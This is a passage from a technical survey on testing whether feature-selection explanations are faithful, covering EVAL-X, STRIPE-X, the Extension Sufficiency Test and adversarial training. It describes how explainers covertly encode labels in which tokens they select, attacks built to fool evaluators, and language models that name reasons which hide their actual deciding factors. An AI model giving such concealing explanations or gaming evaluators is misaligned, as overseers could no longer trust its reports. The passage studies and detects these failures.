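Later work on text has used random masking more often than it has used EVAL-X itself. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) fine-tunes language models on masked text so that they can handle missing words when researchers test an explanation. The paper reports scores that vary less than those from a recursive form of ROAR, and suggests that the difference arises because recursive ROAR leaked the correct label.

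Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, also fine-tune on random masks, and they address the problem of unfamiliar lengths by never removing more during the test than during training. They added increasing amounts of noise to explanations of film-review sentences and yes-or-no questions, then checked whether the test ranked the noisier explanations lower. The test did so almost perfectly, but the standard test without fine-tuning did about as well on both text datasets. The explanations came from a method applied to an already trained classifier, so no generator could have developed a code with its predictor.

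Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, tried to defeat EVAL-X on film reviews. They had a classifier predict the label from the whole review. Then, without using the classifier again, they selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. They could always recover the classifier's prediction from the selected words, and that prediction was right 92.5 per cent of the time.

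| Words selected | Accuracy under EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5 |
| 5 | 77.6 |
| 10 | 83.7 |
| 20 | 89.4 |
| 50 | 91.7 |
| 100 | 92.4 |

Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10 per cent as detection, so selections of 10 words or more went undetected. In a second attack, they trained four imitations of the evaluator and selected words that these imitations associated with the predicted label. A single word was then enough for 84.0 per cent accuracy.

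Hsia and colleagues call any rationale built from the predicted label alone an encoding, which is a broader definition than the one used here. Unlike a full stop, the words in their first attack do predict the label in the full texts, so it is correct for the evaluator to use them as evidence. The selection is deceptive because it leaves out words that point to the other label. If a review calls the acting "superb" and the plot "dull", this method would show only the word that agrees with the label already predicted. EVAL-X is therefore better suited to catching meaningless tokens than one-sided choices of meaningful ones.

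A high score also does not show what the original predictor relied on. Suppose a generator selects praise from the start of positive reviews and complaints from the end of negative ones. The evaluator would classify these words correctly from their meaning, but the original predictor might use only their position.

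## Can label information in the choice of tokens be measured directly?

EVAL-X tests how well the selected words alone predict the label, but not how much information the generator adds by choosing them. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines that extra information as a dependence between the label and the selection, and proposes a way to measure it.

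### What counts as encoding

Let S be a set of positions in a text and X_S the tokens at those positions. Let E_S be 1 if the generator selects exactly those positions and 0 otherwise. The generator encodes if

P(Y | X_S = a, E_S = 1) ≠ P(Y | X_S = a)

for selections that it makes with more than zero probability. The right-hand side covers every review with the tokens a in those positions. The left-hand side covers only the reviews from which the generator selected them.

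In the example of the 2,000 reviews, the full stop and the comma can be treated as two fixed features of every review. Half of the reviews that contain a full stop are positive, compared with 90 per cent of those where the generator kept it, so the generator encodes label information in its choice of symbol. A test on masks alone could miss this code, but the definition detects it because it compares reviews that have the same symbol in the same place.

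Puli and colleagues prove that a generator encodes only if the values it selects don't determine whether it selects them. Among reviews that share those values, the label must also be distributed differently depending on whether the generator selected them. A generator that always keeps the first ten words therefore doesn't encode, and neither does one that chooses between two passages by something unrelated to the label, such as random noise.

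If a rationale predicts the label and doesn't encode it in the choice of tokens, the selected words must themselves be predictive. But a generator can avoid encoding and still be useless, for example by selecting only the full stop from every review.

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, had published nearly the same condition a few months earlier as "label leakage". They also define a stricter condition, "feature leakage", which occurs when the selection reveals anything about the values of unselected features. They prove that a generator avoids both only if the probability of each selection depends solely on the values it selects.

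It is very hard for a generator to select features without its choice leaking information about the features it leaves out. If it must keep exactly one feature, and every combination of feature values can occur, it can avoid leakage only if its choice doesn't depend on the input at all. A text generator that reads a whole review before choosing a phrase will almost always leak something, so the amount of leakage matters more than whether there is any.

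### Three kinds of encoding

In position-based encoding, the label determines which of several uninformative parts the generator keeps. Puli and colleagues imagine a system that distinguishes pneumonia from a common cold. It selects the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and the patient's hair colour when it isn't. Neither feature helps predict pneumonia, but anyone who knows the rule can infer the likely diagnosis from which feature was selected.

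This is the kind that matches a trivial pattern, and the punctuation code is the text version of it. An explainer that uses such a code gives the two classes different explanations, so *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) calls it "consistent", but not sufficient.

Prediction-based encoding uses words that do carry sentiment. Suppose some film reviews have the form "My day was terrible, but the movie was …", ending in either "good" or "not great". A generator predicts from "not great" that the review is negative, then selects "terrible" because that word is in general the stronger sign of a negative review. But "terrible" describes the reviewer's day and also appears in the positive reviews of this form, so its presence is weaker evidence of the label than its selection. Puli and colleagues take this kind of encoding from Hsia and colleagues, whose attack on EVAL-X selected words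 typical of a label already predicted from the full text.

In marginal encoding, the generator hides a control flow feature, such as the troponin value that determines which medical test it shows. The test is real medical evidence, so it isn't a trivial pattern either.

### Three coins

Puli and colleagues use a small example of marginal encoding to compare evaluation methods. The example has three fair coins, a, b and c, each worth 0 or 1. The label equals a when c is 1 and b when c is 0, with probability 0.9 in each case. A generator that can keep only one coin keeps a if c is 1 and b if c is 0.

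Given only that a is 1, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when c is 1) and 0.5 (when c is 0). But if the generator selected a, c must be 1 and the probability is 0.9, so the selection adds information about the label that the value of a doesn't contain.

Knowing only coin c leaves the two labels equally likely, so c counts as a trivial pattern under Liu and colleagues' definition, as does the word "not" in a review. But no one can predict the label properly without c.

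Puli and colleagues classify evaluation methods by how well they detect encoding. A weak detector never gives its best possible score to an explanation that encodes. A strong detector also scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

ROAR, which scores an explanation highly if a new model does badly without the selected features, fails even the weaker requirement. In the coin example, the generator removes a when c is 1, leaving b and c, and removes b when c is 0, leaving a and c. In neither case do the remaining features give any information about the label, so the new model does no better than chance and the encoding generator gets a perfect score.

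Puli and colleagues reach the same conclusion about FRESH, which they define as a version of ROAR that deletes the selected features instead of masking them. The original FRESH builds a classifier by training it on the selected text, not on the remainder. Using that classifier's accuracy as the score wouldn't help here, because the classifier would learn this generator's rule and be right 90 per cent of the time, as often as a model given all three coins.

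EVAL-X is a weak detector. Its score here is the average logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gives to the correct label. The best possible score requires the selected values to predict the label as well as the whole input does, which leaves nothing for the selection to add. But a generator limited to one coin can't reach that score, and among the imperfect options, EVAL-X prefers the encoder:

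encoder: 0.9 ln 0.7 + 0.1 ln 0.3 ≈ −0.44

always c: ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69

In the first term of the encoder's score, the selected coin matches the label nine times in ten, but the evaluator gives a match a probability of only 0.7 because it doesn't know why the generator selected that coin. The encoder still scores higher than always selecting c, which doesn't encode, so EVAL-X isn't a strong detector.

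Accuracy is even less discriminating. An evaluator that predicts the value of the kept coin would be right 90 per cent of the time for the encoder, the same as for a selection that includes c. Puli and colleagues found that several encoding explanations in their simulations matched the optimum on accuracy and AUROC, so an EVAL-X test that reports only these may not be even a weak detector.

### Charging for the extra information

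ENCODE-METER is their measure of what the selection adds. It is the mutual information between the label and the event of selection, given the selected values, averaged over the selections that the generator makes:

ENCODE-METER = average of I(E_S ; Y | X_S = a)

It is zero if and only if the generator doesn't encode. STRIPE-X subtracts it from the EVAL-X score, with a weight α:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × ENCODE-METER

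Both parts are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

For the coins, suppose again that a is 1. Without knowing the selection, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, which leaves 0.611 nats of uncertainty. If the generator selected a, the probability is 0.9 and the uncertainty 0.325 nats. If it didn't, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty 0.693 nats. Each case occurs half the time, so the selection adds

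0.611 − ½(0.325 + 0.693) ≈ 0.10 nats

The other values of a and b give the same result by symmetry. Puli and colleagues use a weight of 20 in all their experiments, which produces these scores:

| What the generator keeps | EVAL-X | ENCODE-METER | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, plus a or b according to c | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Always a | −0.61 | 0 | −0.61 |
| Always c | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| a or b according to c, without c | −0.44 | 0.10 | −2.5 |

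If the probabilities are exact, a generator that doesn't encode has a STRIPE-X score of at least −H(Y), the score for guessing from the class frequencies (−0.69 for two equally common classes). A lower score is therefore a sign of encoding, even without a second explanation to compare it with.

The punctuation code in the 2,000 reviews would score far lower than the coins. A lone full stop or comma gives an ideal evaluator no information, so the EVAL-X score is −0.69. The selection adds 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats, which lowers STRIPE-X to about −8.1. Any positive weight would push STRIPE-X below the threshold, because the EVAL-X score already equals the threshold. A large weight is needed only when the selected parts are themselves informative.

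EVAL-X and ENCODE-METER are more useful separately than as a sum. An EVAL-X score near −H(Y) with a high ENCODE-METER suggests that the generator encodes the label in trivial patterns. If EVAL-X is well above −H(Y) and ENCODE-METER is still high, the generator is probably selecting real evidence, but choosing it based on information it leaves out of the rationale.

### Cats and dogs

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on composite images of four patches. The two patches on the left show a colour, and the two on the right each show a cat or a dog. If the colour is blue, the upper animal determines the label, and if it is red, the lower one does. The researchers wrote the selection rules by hand, so they knew which ones encoded the label.

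| Selected patches | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and the animal that counts | No | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower animal | No | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Upper or lower colour patch, according to the predicted label | Position-based | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best matches the predicted label | Prediction-based | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
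| Only the animal that counts | Marginal | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

Higher scores are better in every column. ROAR gave two encoders the same score as the best explanation. EVAL-X ranked the best explanation first but placed those two encoders above the fixed selection. Only STRIPE-X ranked all three encoders below both the best explanation and the fixed selection. It also flagged REAL-X, which selected the same patch as the marginal encoder in every image.

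ROAR did give the position-based encoder its lowest score. That encoder removes only a patch of colour, so most of the evidence remains in the image, just as most of a beer review remains when the generator selects only a full stop. ROAR's weakness as a detector is therefore little evidence of how it would handle trivial patterns, which are the main concern on clean data.

### How far to trust the estimates

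The true probabilities are unknown for real images and texts, so STRIPE-X estimates them with trained models. The EVAL-X evaluator supplies the first part. For the second, another classifier predicts whether the generator would select a given subset, once from the subset's values alone and once from the values plus the label. If the label improves the prediction, the selection and the label are dependent given the values.

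The cats-and-dogs scores show how large the errors can be. With perfect recognition of the animals and equal numbers of cats and dogs, the EVAL-X score of the best explanation would be 0, because colour and animal together determine the label. The trained evaluator gave it −0.34. For the marginal encoder, ENCODE-METER should be about 0.22 nats, but the difference between the encoder's two scores in the table, divided by the weight of 20, implies an estimate of only 0.02.

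An underestimate of that size makes the choice of weight important. With a weight of 10 instead of 20, the marginal encoder's score would have been −0.64, just above the threshold of −0.69, and the encoder would have gone undetected. A larger weight risks wrongly flagging explanations that don't encode, because it magnifies errors in their scores. A penalty that should have been zero already lowered the score of the best explanation in the table by 0.04. Puli and colleagues chose 20 because it separated the known encoders from the known non-encoders, but a user with an unfamiliar generator has no such examples for calibration.

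The theory doesn't supply a universal weight either. STRIPE-X is provably a strong detector because, for any encoding explanation and any non-encoding one, a large enough weight ranks the two correctly, but how large it must be depends on the pair. An encoder with an EVAL-X score of −0.33 and an ENCODE-METER of 0.001 nats would need a weight of more than 360 to fall below −0.69. In a finite problem with deterministic selections, a single weight works for all pairs, but it could be enormous. Reporting ENCODE-METER separately avoids having to choose a weight, but it requires deciding how far above zero is too much.

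Errors in the evaluator alone can reverse an EVAL-X result. Puli and colleagues describe an evaluator that has wrongly learned to treat one noise feature as certain proof of class 1 and another as certain proof of class 0. A generator that selects the first for class 1 and the second for class 0 then gets a perfect EVAL-X score from pure noise. ENCODE-METER should still detect this, because its second classifier trains on the true labels, which would predict the selection exactly. With a weight of 20, the penalty would be about 13.9.

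Oosterhuis and colleagues avoided trained evaluators by using a problem small enough to solve exactly. It has ten binary features, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the label is calculated from products of pairs of features. They used linear programming to find the lowest error that a generator without leakage could achieve for each average number of selected features. Any method that achieves a lower error must be leaking. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all did so at some settings, and TabNet predicted the label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on all ten. This is strong evidence about those methods on that problem, but the calculation isn't feasible for text.

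ENCODE-METER is also hard to apply to text, because the published procedure treats each distinct selection as a category and trains a classifier to predict the category. A generator that keeps 14 of 145 tokens will seldom make the same selection twice, so nearly every review would be its own category. Puli and colleagues didn't try ENCODE-METER on a trained rationale generator for beer or hotel reviews.

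They describe an alternative that wouldn't need these categories. A generative model fills in the unselected part of the input many times, with the selected values and a label held fixed, and the generator makes a selection from each version. If the generator makes the original selection more often for one label than for the other, its choice of tokens encodes label information. For reviews, a language model could write the missing text, but the result would depend on how realistic that text was.

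The simple counts that can check an attacker's candidate tokens also give the mutual information between the label and whether the generator kept a given token, among the reviews that contain it. This cruder measure would miss a position code, but it would recover the full 0.53 bits from the punctuation code without a trained evaluator.

### The data's label or the model's answer

All these scores depend on what Y stands for. Puli and colleagues point out that papers on explanation often don't distinguish between finding the parts of an input that predict the true label and finding the parts that account for a particular model's output. Y comes from the data in the first case and should be drawn from the model in the second. The formulas are the same, but the results can differ.

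In the punctuation code, the selection adds 0.53 bits when measured with the true labels. It adds a full bit when measured with the system's own outputs, because the system predicts "positive" exactly when the generator has kept a full stop. If we replace the predictor with one that always predicts "positive", the measure stays at 0.53 bits with the true labels but drops to zero with the outputs, since they no longer vary.

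When encoding is measured with true labels, it is a property of the generator. A positive result shows that a code is available, but not that the predictor uses it. The attacker, by contrast, tests only the predictor. Replacing the true labels with the system's outputs makes the measurement depend on the predictor too, but a positive result still doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor has learned a code. For example, if a review contains both praise and criticism and the generator passes on only one, the output will depend on which one it selected, even if the predictor processes the words according to their ordinary meaning.

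### Language models that select their own evidence

Puli and colleagues also applied STRIPE-X to Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They generated 10,000 short reviews from the template "My day was … and the movie was …", with an adjective in each gap. A second sentence, either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", determined which adjective described the film. The model had to give the sentiment and select the words that explained its answer.

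When the second sentence of a review applied "resplendent" to the day and "hollow" to the film, Llama 3 selected only "hollow". When that sentence reversed the adjectives, Llama 3 selected only "resplendent". In more than 70 per cent of the data, it selected the adjective that applied to the film but not the sentence that determined which adjective applied. This is marginal encoding, and the second sentence plays the role of coin c.

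The EVAL-X score was −0.497 and ENCODE-METER was 0.114 nats, which gives a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69. The calculation covered only the five most common selections, which accounted for 8,136 of the reviews. A larger concern is that the prompt instructed the model to include all the words it had looked at, but also to select "as few words as possible". A model that followed the second instruction would drop the longer sentence, so the result may reflect the prompt more than how Llama 3 explains itself.

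This setup also differs from a rationale generator in that Llama 3 received the whole review before answering, and no second network had to classify from the selected words, so no predictor could have learned to decode its selections. Such explanations would instead harm a reader, who would conclude that only the adjective mattered, or a smaller model trained on them.

The result is from 2024, and later work has moved from selected words to explanations in general. *Mind the Gap* tested models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. It found that the words the models selected largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the models' actual reasoning.

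*What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) extends the idea behind STRIPE-X to free text. A written explanation has no fixed set of positions, so the definition of encoding doesn't apply to it directly. The paper instead tests whether an explanation contains enough information to account for the model's output. In this test, called SCSuff, the model explains its answer and then writes other inputs that could have had the same explanation. The model's answers to those inputs are then compared with its original answer. If the explanation were just "hollow", for example, some of the new reviews might reverse the adjectives, and the answers would change.

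Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient by this standard, and that sufficiency was only weakly related to a model's size or accuracy. They let each model write its own alternatives because sufficiency depends on which inputs are considered possible. They prove that if a model's output can vary while the explanation stays the same, that explanation can be sufficient under one distribution of inputs and insufficient under another.

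Encoding also depends on the distribution. If 99 per cent of tosses of coin c came up 1, the same selection rule would add only about 0.005 nats, compared with 0.10 for a fair coin. The concealed feature would hardly ever vary, so there would be little to conceal. A low ENCODE-METER value on one set of reviews therefore doesn't guarantee a low value on reviews from another site.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models by changing the input. Eight models and settings from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families chose a financial adviser for each of 100 invented clients, then named the three facts about the client that had influenced them most. The researchers masked all the facts but one and recorded how often the model still made the same choice. In 58.1 per cent of responses, an unnamed fact preserved the choice more often than the weakest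 of the three named ones. In a second task, rating how risky a prompt was, the figure was 8.9 per cent.

Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning from none to the highest setting reduced the share of adviser responses with such an omission from 76 to 40 per cent, and the share for the prompts from 25 to 3 per cent. But a test that keeps only one fact at a time can't detect the omission of a control flow feature that matters only in combination with others. Coin c would get a low score, because the label is still 50:50 when only c is known. Pawar and colleagues also changed one fact at a time and left the rest intact. This test suits such features better, because flipping c changes the best prediction whenever a and b differ. By that measure, an unnamed fact scored higher than a named one in 57.6 per cent of adviser responses and 25.8 per cent of prompt ratings.

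## Do perturbation tests catch uninformative explanations?

Pawar and colleagues used a perturbation test when they masked or changed facts about a client. A perturbation test alters part of an input and checks whether the model's answer changes. It only requires running the trained model again, with no separately trained evaluator or estimate of mutual information.

A sufficiency test alters what the model did not select. If the selected part was enough for the prediction, the prediction should stay the same. A necessity test alters the selected part, and the prediction should then change. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, give the usual scores for text, where the necessity score goes by the name of comprehensiveness:

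sufficiency = f(X)_ŷ − f(rationale only)_ŷ

comprehensiveness = f(X)_ŷ − f(everything except the rationale)_ŷ

Here ŷ is the class the model predicts from the full text, and f(·)_ŷ is the probability it gives that class. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 from a full review, 0.85 from the rationale and 0.40 from the remaining words. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 (lower is better), and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 (higher is better).

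When a model consists of a generator and a predictor, f has to include both, because every rationale would pass if the mask stayed fixed. When the generator runs again on the altered text, blanking "pleasant" in one of the 2,000 reviews might make it keep a comma instead of a full stop. The prediction would then change even though the full stop is still in the review.

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that sufficiency scores for ordinary text classifiers reflect the influence of words outside the rationale. The scores are therefore a poor measure of how informative a rationale is, but a hidden code would produce the kind of outside influence they reflect.

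### How a green node passes

In the earlier example of a coloured graph with six red and four blue nodes, the generator selects the green node to signal class 0 (violet would signal class 1). Azzolin and colleagues show that several standard tests accept this explanation.

A test that deletes only edges leaves all the nodes in place. Red nodes still outnumber blue nodes six to four, so the generator selects the green node again and the prediction stays at class 0. The green node therefore passes the test, as the violet node would in a class 1 graph.

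Deleting everything unselected leaves only the green node. With no red or blue nodes, the two colors tie, which the model's rule counts as class 0, so the prediction again stays the same. This test does catch the violet node. A graph containing only that node is also a tie, so the prediction changes from class 1 to class 0.

A necessity test deletes the green node. The predictor then receives neither of its two signals and gives each class a probability of 0.5. This change raises the explanation's necessity score, as deleting a full stop would in the punctuation code. Requiring both sufficiency and necessity therefore doesn't help. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which introduced SMGNN, combines the two scores in a harmonic mean, but the green node scores well on both when the tests delete either the whole explanation or everything outside it.

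Another kind of sufficiency test replaces the unselected part of a graph with the unselected part of another graph. In the version Azzolin and colleagues used, both graphs have the same label. Our graph of class 0 therefore receives red and blue nodes from another graph of class 0, where blue doesn't outnumber red either, so the swap shouldn't change the generator's selection.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

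Azzolin and colleagues presented an alternative at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. Their Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) searches for a graph between the explanation and the full input that changes the prediction:

EST(R, G) = max over R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G of d( g(e(G)), g(e(G′)) )

G is the full graph, R the explanation, e the generator, g the predictor and d a distance between two outputs. Each G′ contains all of R and any subset of G's other nodes and edges. A score of zero means no such graph changes the output.

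In the twelve-node example, there are 2,048 ways to keep or drop the eleven unselected nodes, even without counting edges, so the practical version tests a random sample of 50. It keeps each unselected node with probability one half, then does the same with the unselected edges between the remaining nodes. It uses the largest change rather than the average, so a single revealing deletion is enough to catch an uninformative explanation.

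To compare tests, Azzolin and colleagues use the rejection ratio, the share of explanations that a test judges unfaithful. For a set D of graphs and their explanations, a sufficiency test has the ratio

RejRatio(D) = (1/|D|) Σ max over G′ of 1{ g(e(G)) ≠ g(e(G′)) }

The last term is 1 if the two predictions differ and 0 if they agree. With two classes, a prediction also counts as changed if its probability moves into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A necessity test reverses the condition, so an explanation fails if some perturbation leaves the prediction unchanged.

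For a model that follows the green-and-violet rule exactly, we can calculate the chance that the test catches the uninformative explanation. A random sample from the graph with six red and four blue nodes has more blue than red about 17 per cent of the time, so 50 samples are almost certain to include one that changes the prediction. With 60 red and 40 blue nodes, the chance is 1.8 per cent per sample and about 59 per cent over 50 samples. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance over 50 samples is only about 2 per cent. The test is therefore much weaker on large, lopsided graphs, even though the explanation is just as uninformative there.

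### Explanations known to be uninformative

Researchers had usually validated such tests against human annotations or against explanations with increasing amounts of noise. Azzolin and colleagues instead used models they had trained to give uninformative explanations, such as background pixels for digits and punctuation for film-review sentences. An ideal test would reject all these explanations. The table gives the range of average rejection ratios for the GSAT, DIR and SMGNN designs.

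| Explanations rejected (%) | Coloured nodes | Digits | Molecules | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything unselected | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Delete unselected edges at random | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swap the unselected part | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| EST | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

EST is the only one of these tests whose rejection ratio never falls close to zero, but it still failed to reject about half of the explanations for coloured nodes and sentences. A larger sample helps somewhat. For GSAT on the coloured graphs, EST's rejection ratio rose to about 65 per cent as the sample budget grew towards 1,000, while the other tests levelled off at about 17 per cent or didn't improve.

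A test could also score well here by rejecting nearly every explanation. To check for this, Azzolin and colleagues trained models to select all the evidence the task requires, such as every red node in a graph of class 0, or the whole digit and its neighbouring pixels. EST rejected 1 per cent of these models' explanations on the coloured graphs and 1 to 7 per cent on the digits.

The swap test rejected 76 to 93 per cent of the adequate explanations on the coloured graphs, but accepted nearly all the uninformative ones. For example, if the explanation consists of all three red nodes in a small graph of class 0 and the swap brings in 50 blue nodes from a larger graph of the same class, blue becomes the majority and the test rejects the explanation. The swap test's 99 per cent on digits is also less impressive because it rejected 35 to 86 per cent of the adequate explanations there.

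### Explanations from ordinary training

Azzolin and colleagues also trained the three designs with their normal objectives, but chose settings that favour small explanations. The last column describes explanations from individual runs, and these can differ between runs.

| Graphs | Model | Accuracy (%) | Rejected by EST (%) | What it selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | 59.3 | One red or one blue node |
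| Coloured nodes | DIR, 1% of nodes | 98.0 | 70.2 | The violet node or one blue node |
| Coloured nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | 86.8 | Green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | 2.4 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | 99.5 | Background pixels |
| Sentences | GSAT | 84.0 | 0.0 | The whole sentence |
| Sentences | DIR, 10% of nodes | 82.5 | 49.5 | Punctuation and stop words |
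| Sentences | SMGNN | 83.0 | 4.3 | Emotional words |

SMGNN's result on the digits is the most striking, but it isn't clear evidence of a code. SMGNN gives each node a score between 0 and 1 and doesn't have to drop any node completely. Its scores on the digits were sometimes all close to zero, so the researchers rescaled them within each image before applying a threshold of 0.5. The predictor may therefore have received faint information about the digit from pixels that the published explanation leaves out. The 99.5 per cent figure shows that the highlighted pixels don't account for the prediction, but the predictor could have used this faint information rather than a code in the choice of background pixels.

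DIR's explanations for sentences are closer to the punctuation code. Azzolin and colleagues added one comma and one full stop to every sentence. Both symbols were unconnected to the other words and represented by fixed numbers, so neither could carry any sentiment. In the run they illustrate, DIR selected these two symbols for negative sentences, such as "the plot is nothing but boilerplate clichés from start to finish". EST rejected this explanation, but the tests that delete everything unselected or delete only edges accepted it.

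For positive sentences, the same run often selected stop words, which are common words such as "and" and "by". These selections are harder to interpret because a language model had converted each word into numbers that also reflect the surrounding words. The numbers for "and" in an enthusiastic sentence may therefore reflect some of its enthusiasm. A person reading the explanation would learn nothing from "and", but the predictor might be able to use those numbers, even without a code.

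### How tight limits contribute

Each coloured graph has at most 100 red and blue nodes. If DIR may keep only 1 per cent of the nodes, it keeps about one, which can't show which colour is in the majority. The generator can then only signal the class through its choice of node or leave the predictor guessing. Yet cutting the share of nodes DIR kept from 50 to 1 per cent reduced its accuracy only from 99.8 to 98.0 per cent. On sentences, cutting the share of text kept from 60 to 10 per cent reduced accuracy from 84.3 to 82.5 per cent. A developer who checked only accuracy would see little reason to relax the limit.

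For SMGNN on the digits, the researchers penalised selected nodes a hundred times more strongly than in their standard training. They don't report rejection ratios for the looser settings, so the size of the effect is unknown. A tight limit isn't the only cause, because GSAT kept its standard settings on the coloured graphs and EST still rejected more than half of its explanations.

A tight limit can also make a model worse. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) strengthened SMGNN's penalty on artificial graphs whose class depends on which of two small shapes they contain. Accuracy was 95 to 97 per cent with weaker penalties, but fell to about 93 per cent and then 81 per cent with the two strongest. They also ran the model a second time on its own explanation. The edges that determine the class kept nearly the same scores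 under a weak penalty, but under a strong one their scores shifted as the surrounding edges changed. Tai and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty left the model unable to mark all the important edges reliably. This problem shows up as a fall in accuracy, but accuracy stays high when a selector successfully encodes the class in its explanation.

### False alarms from unnatural inputs

Deleting parts of a graph can produce inputs unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this distribution shift with photographs. Hase and colleagues argue that a model's response to such inputs depends partly on chance factors, such as its random starting weights, because the model had no relevant data to learn from. A test score then doesn't measure what people think it measures.

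Their remedy is to add a randomly masked copy of every training text, keeping between 5 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Average accuracy on six datasets fell by only 0.7 points. In a rationale system, the predictor already trains on incomplete texts, but the generator doesn't, so the masked copies would have to pass through the generator too. This would produce a different model that might make different selections, so the remedy is better suited to preparing a model for testing than to auditing one already in use.

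EST is particularly prone to false alarms because it rejects an explanation if the prediction changes in even one of 50 attempts. If each unnatural graph had a 2 per cent chance of changing the prediction for irrelevant reasons, EST would wrongly reject about 64 per cent of good explanations. More attempts would detect more codes but also reject more good explanations. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider wrongly accepting an explanation more harmful than wrongly rejecting one. Their check on adequate explanations suggests that the actual error rate is low for the coloured graphs and digits, but it didn't cover the molecules or sentences.

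The rule about probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 can itself cause false alarms. One example molecule had a predicted probability of 0.594 before any deletion, so EST could reject its explanation even if the deletions didn't change the prediction. Such borderline cases may have raised the rejection ratios on molecules, which were 64.5 per cent for GSAT and 75.2 per cent for SMGNN after ordinary training.

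More natural replacements would avoid some of these problems but can leave a code undetected. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) keeps every edge and replaces the features of masked nodes by shuffling features within the graph, then averages over ten shuffles. It still uses the scores only to compare methods, because shuffling can also produce unfamiliar graphs. If we shuffled the colours among the unselected red and blue nodes, the number of each colour would stay the same, so the green node would pass the test.

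### What deletion can miss

EST only checks whether an explanation leaves something out. GSAT passed the test on sentences by selecting every word, which is sufficient but doesn't show which words mattered. A rationale that contained both real evidence and a meaningless full stop could also pass.

An uninformative explanation can pass even if it is as small as possible. Suppose a coloured graph has ten red nodes, one green node and no blue ones, and the generator selects the green node. Deleting nodes can't create a blue majority, so EST accepts the explanation however many graphs it tries. Azzolin and colleagues prove that a complete search accepts every "prime implicant" explanation, meaning one that guarantees the prediction whatever else remains in the graph and contains no smaller explanation that also does. They leave open whether a prime implicant can be degenerate. The green node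 is a degenerate prime implicant under their rule that explanations can't be empty.

Deletion can also miss a feature that affects predictions only when it is replaced. In the digit models that Azzolin and colleagues trained to give human-like explanations, the concealed evidence was two coloured patches indicating the class. When they swapped the colours for those of another class, accuracy fell from almost 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent for SMGNN and 3.4 per cent for GSAT. Nearly every prediction therefore depended on the patches, but EST rejected only 50.7 and 54.0 per cent of the explanations. This is probably because a model can often use the digit instead when the patches are deleted, whereas the wrong colours lead it to the wrong class.

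A developer can also design a model to score well on these tests. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that detects when words are missing from a text and adjusts the model's confidence accordingly. On film reviews, it raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for one explanation method without changing the predictions on complete reviews. Randomly chosen explanations scored 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for the best method without it. A similar wrapper could in principle keep predictions constant under EST, though ordinary joint training does not reward a model for doing this.

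### Applying the test to text

As of December 2026, no published work seems to have applied EST to a generator that selects tokens from beer or hotel reviews. The sentence graphs are the closest case, since each word is a node, but they are much shorter than most reviews.

A version for tokens would keep the rationale, blank each other token with probability one half, and rerun the generator and predictor, up to 50 times. If the rationale were just a full stop and the generator had inferred the class from the other words, some of these deletions should change both the generator's choice and the prediction.

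Repetition would make detection harder in long reviews. Suppose five words each show that a review is positive, and the generator switches to a comma only when all five are blanked. This happens in one sample in 32, so 50 samples would expose the code about 80 per cent of the time. With ten such words, the figure would be about 5 per cent. Blanking 90 per cent of the unselected tokens would make detection almost certain even with ten words, but it would also give the generator texts far less like those it trained on.

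## Does training the predictor against the attacker's selections help?

Detecting a code doesn't remove it, so the developer still has to train a better model. Every attacker selection that fools the predictor can become a training example. If the attacker has selected only a full stop, the predictor should favour neither class. Liu, Niu and colleagues therefore run the attacker throughout training and train the predictor to give both classes a probability of 0.5 whenever it receives the attacker's selections. They call the method A2I, short for "attack to inspection and instruction".

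### The combined loss

With Z for the generator's selection and Z_A for the attacker's, the generator and predictor minimise

H_c(Y, f_p(Z)) + H_c([0.5, 0.5], f_p(Z_A))

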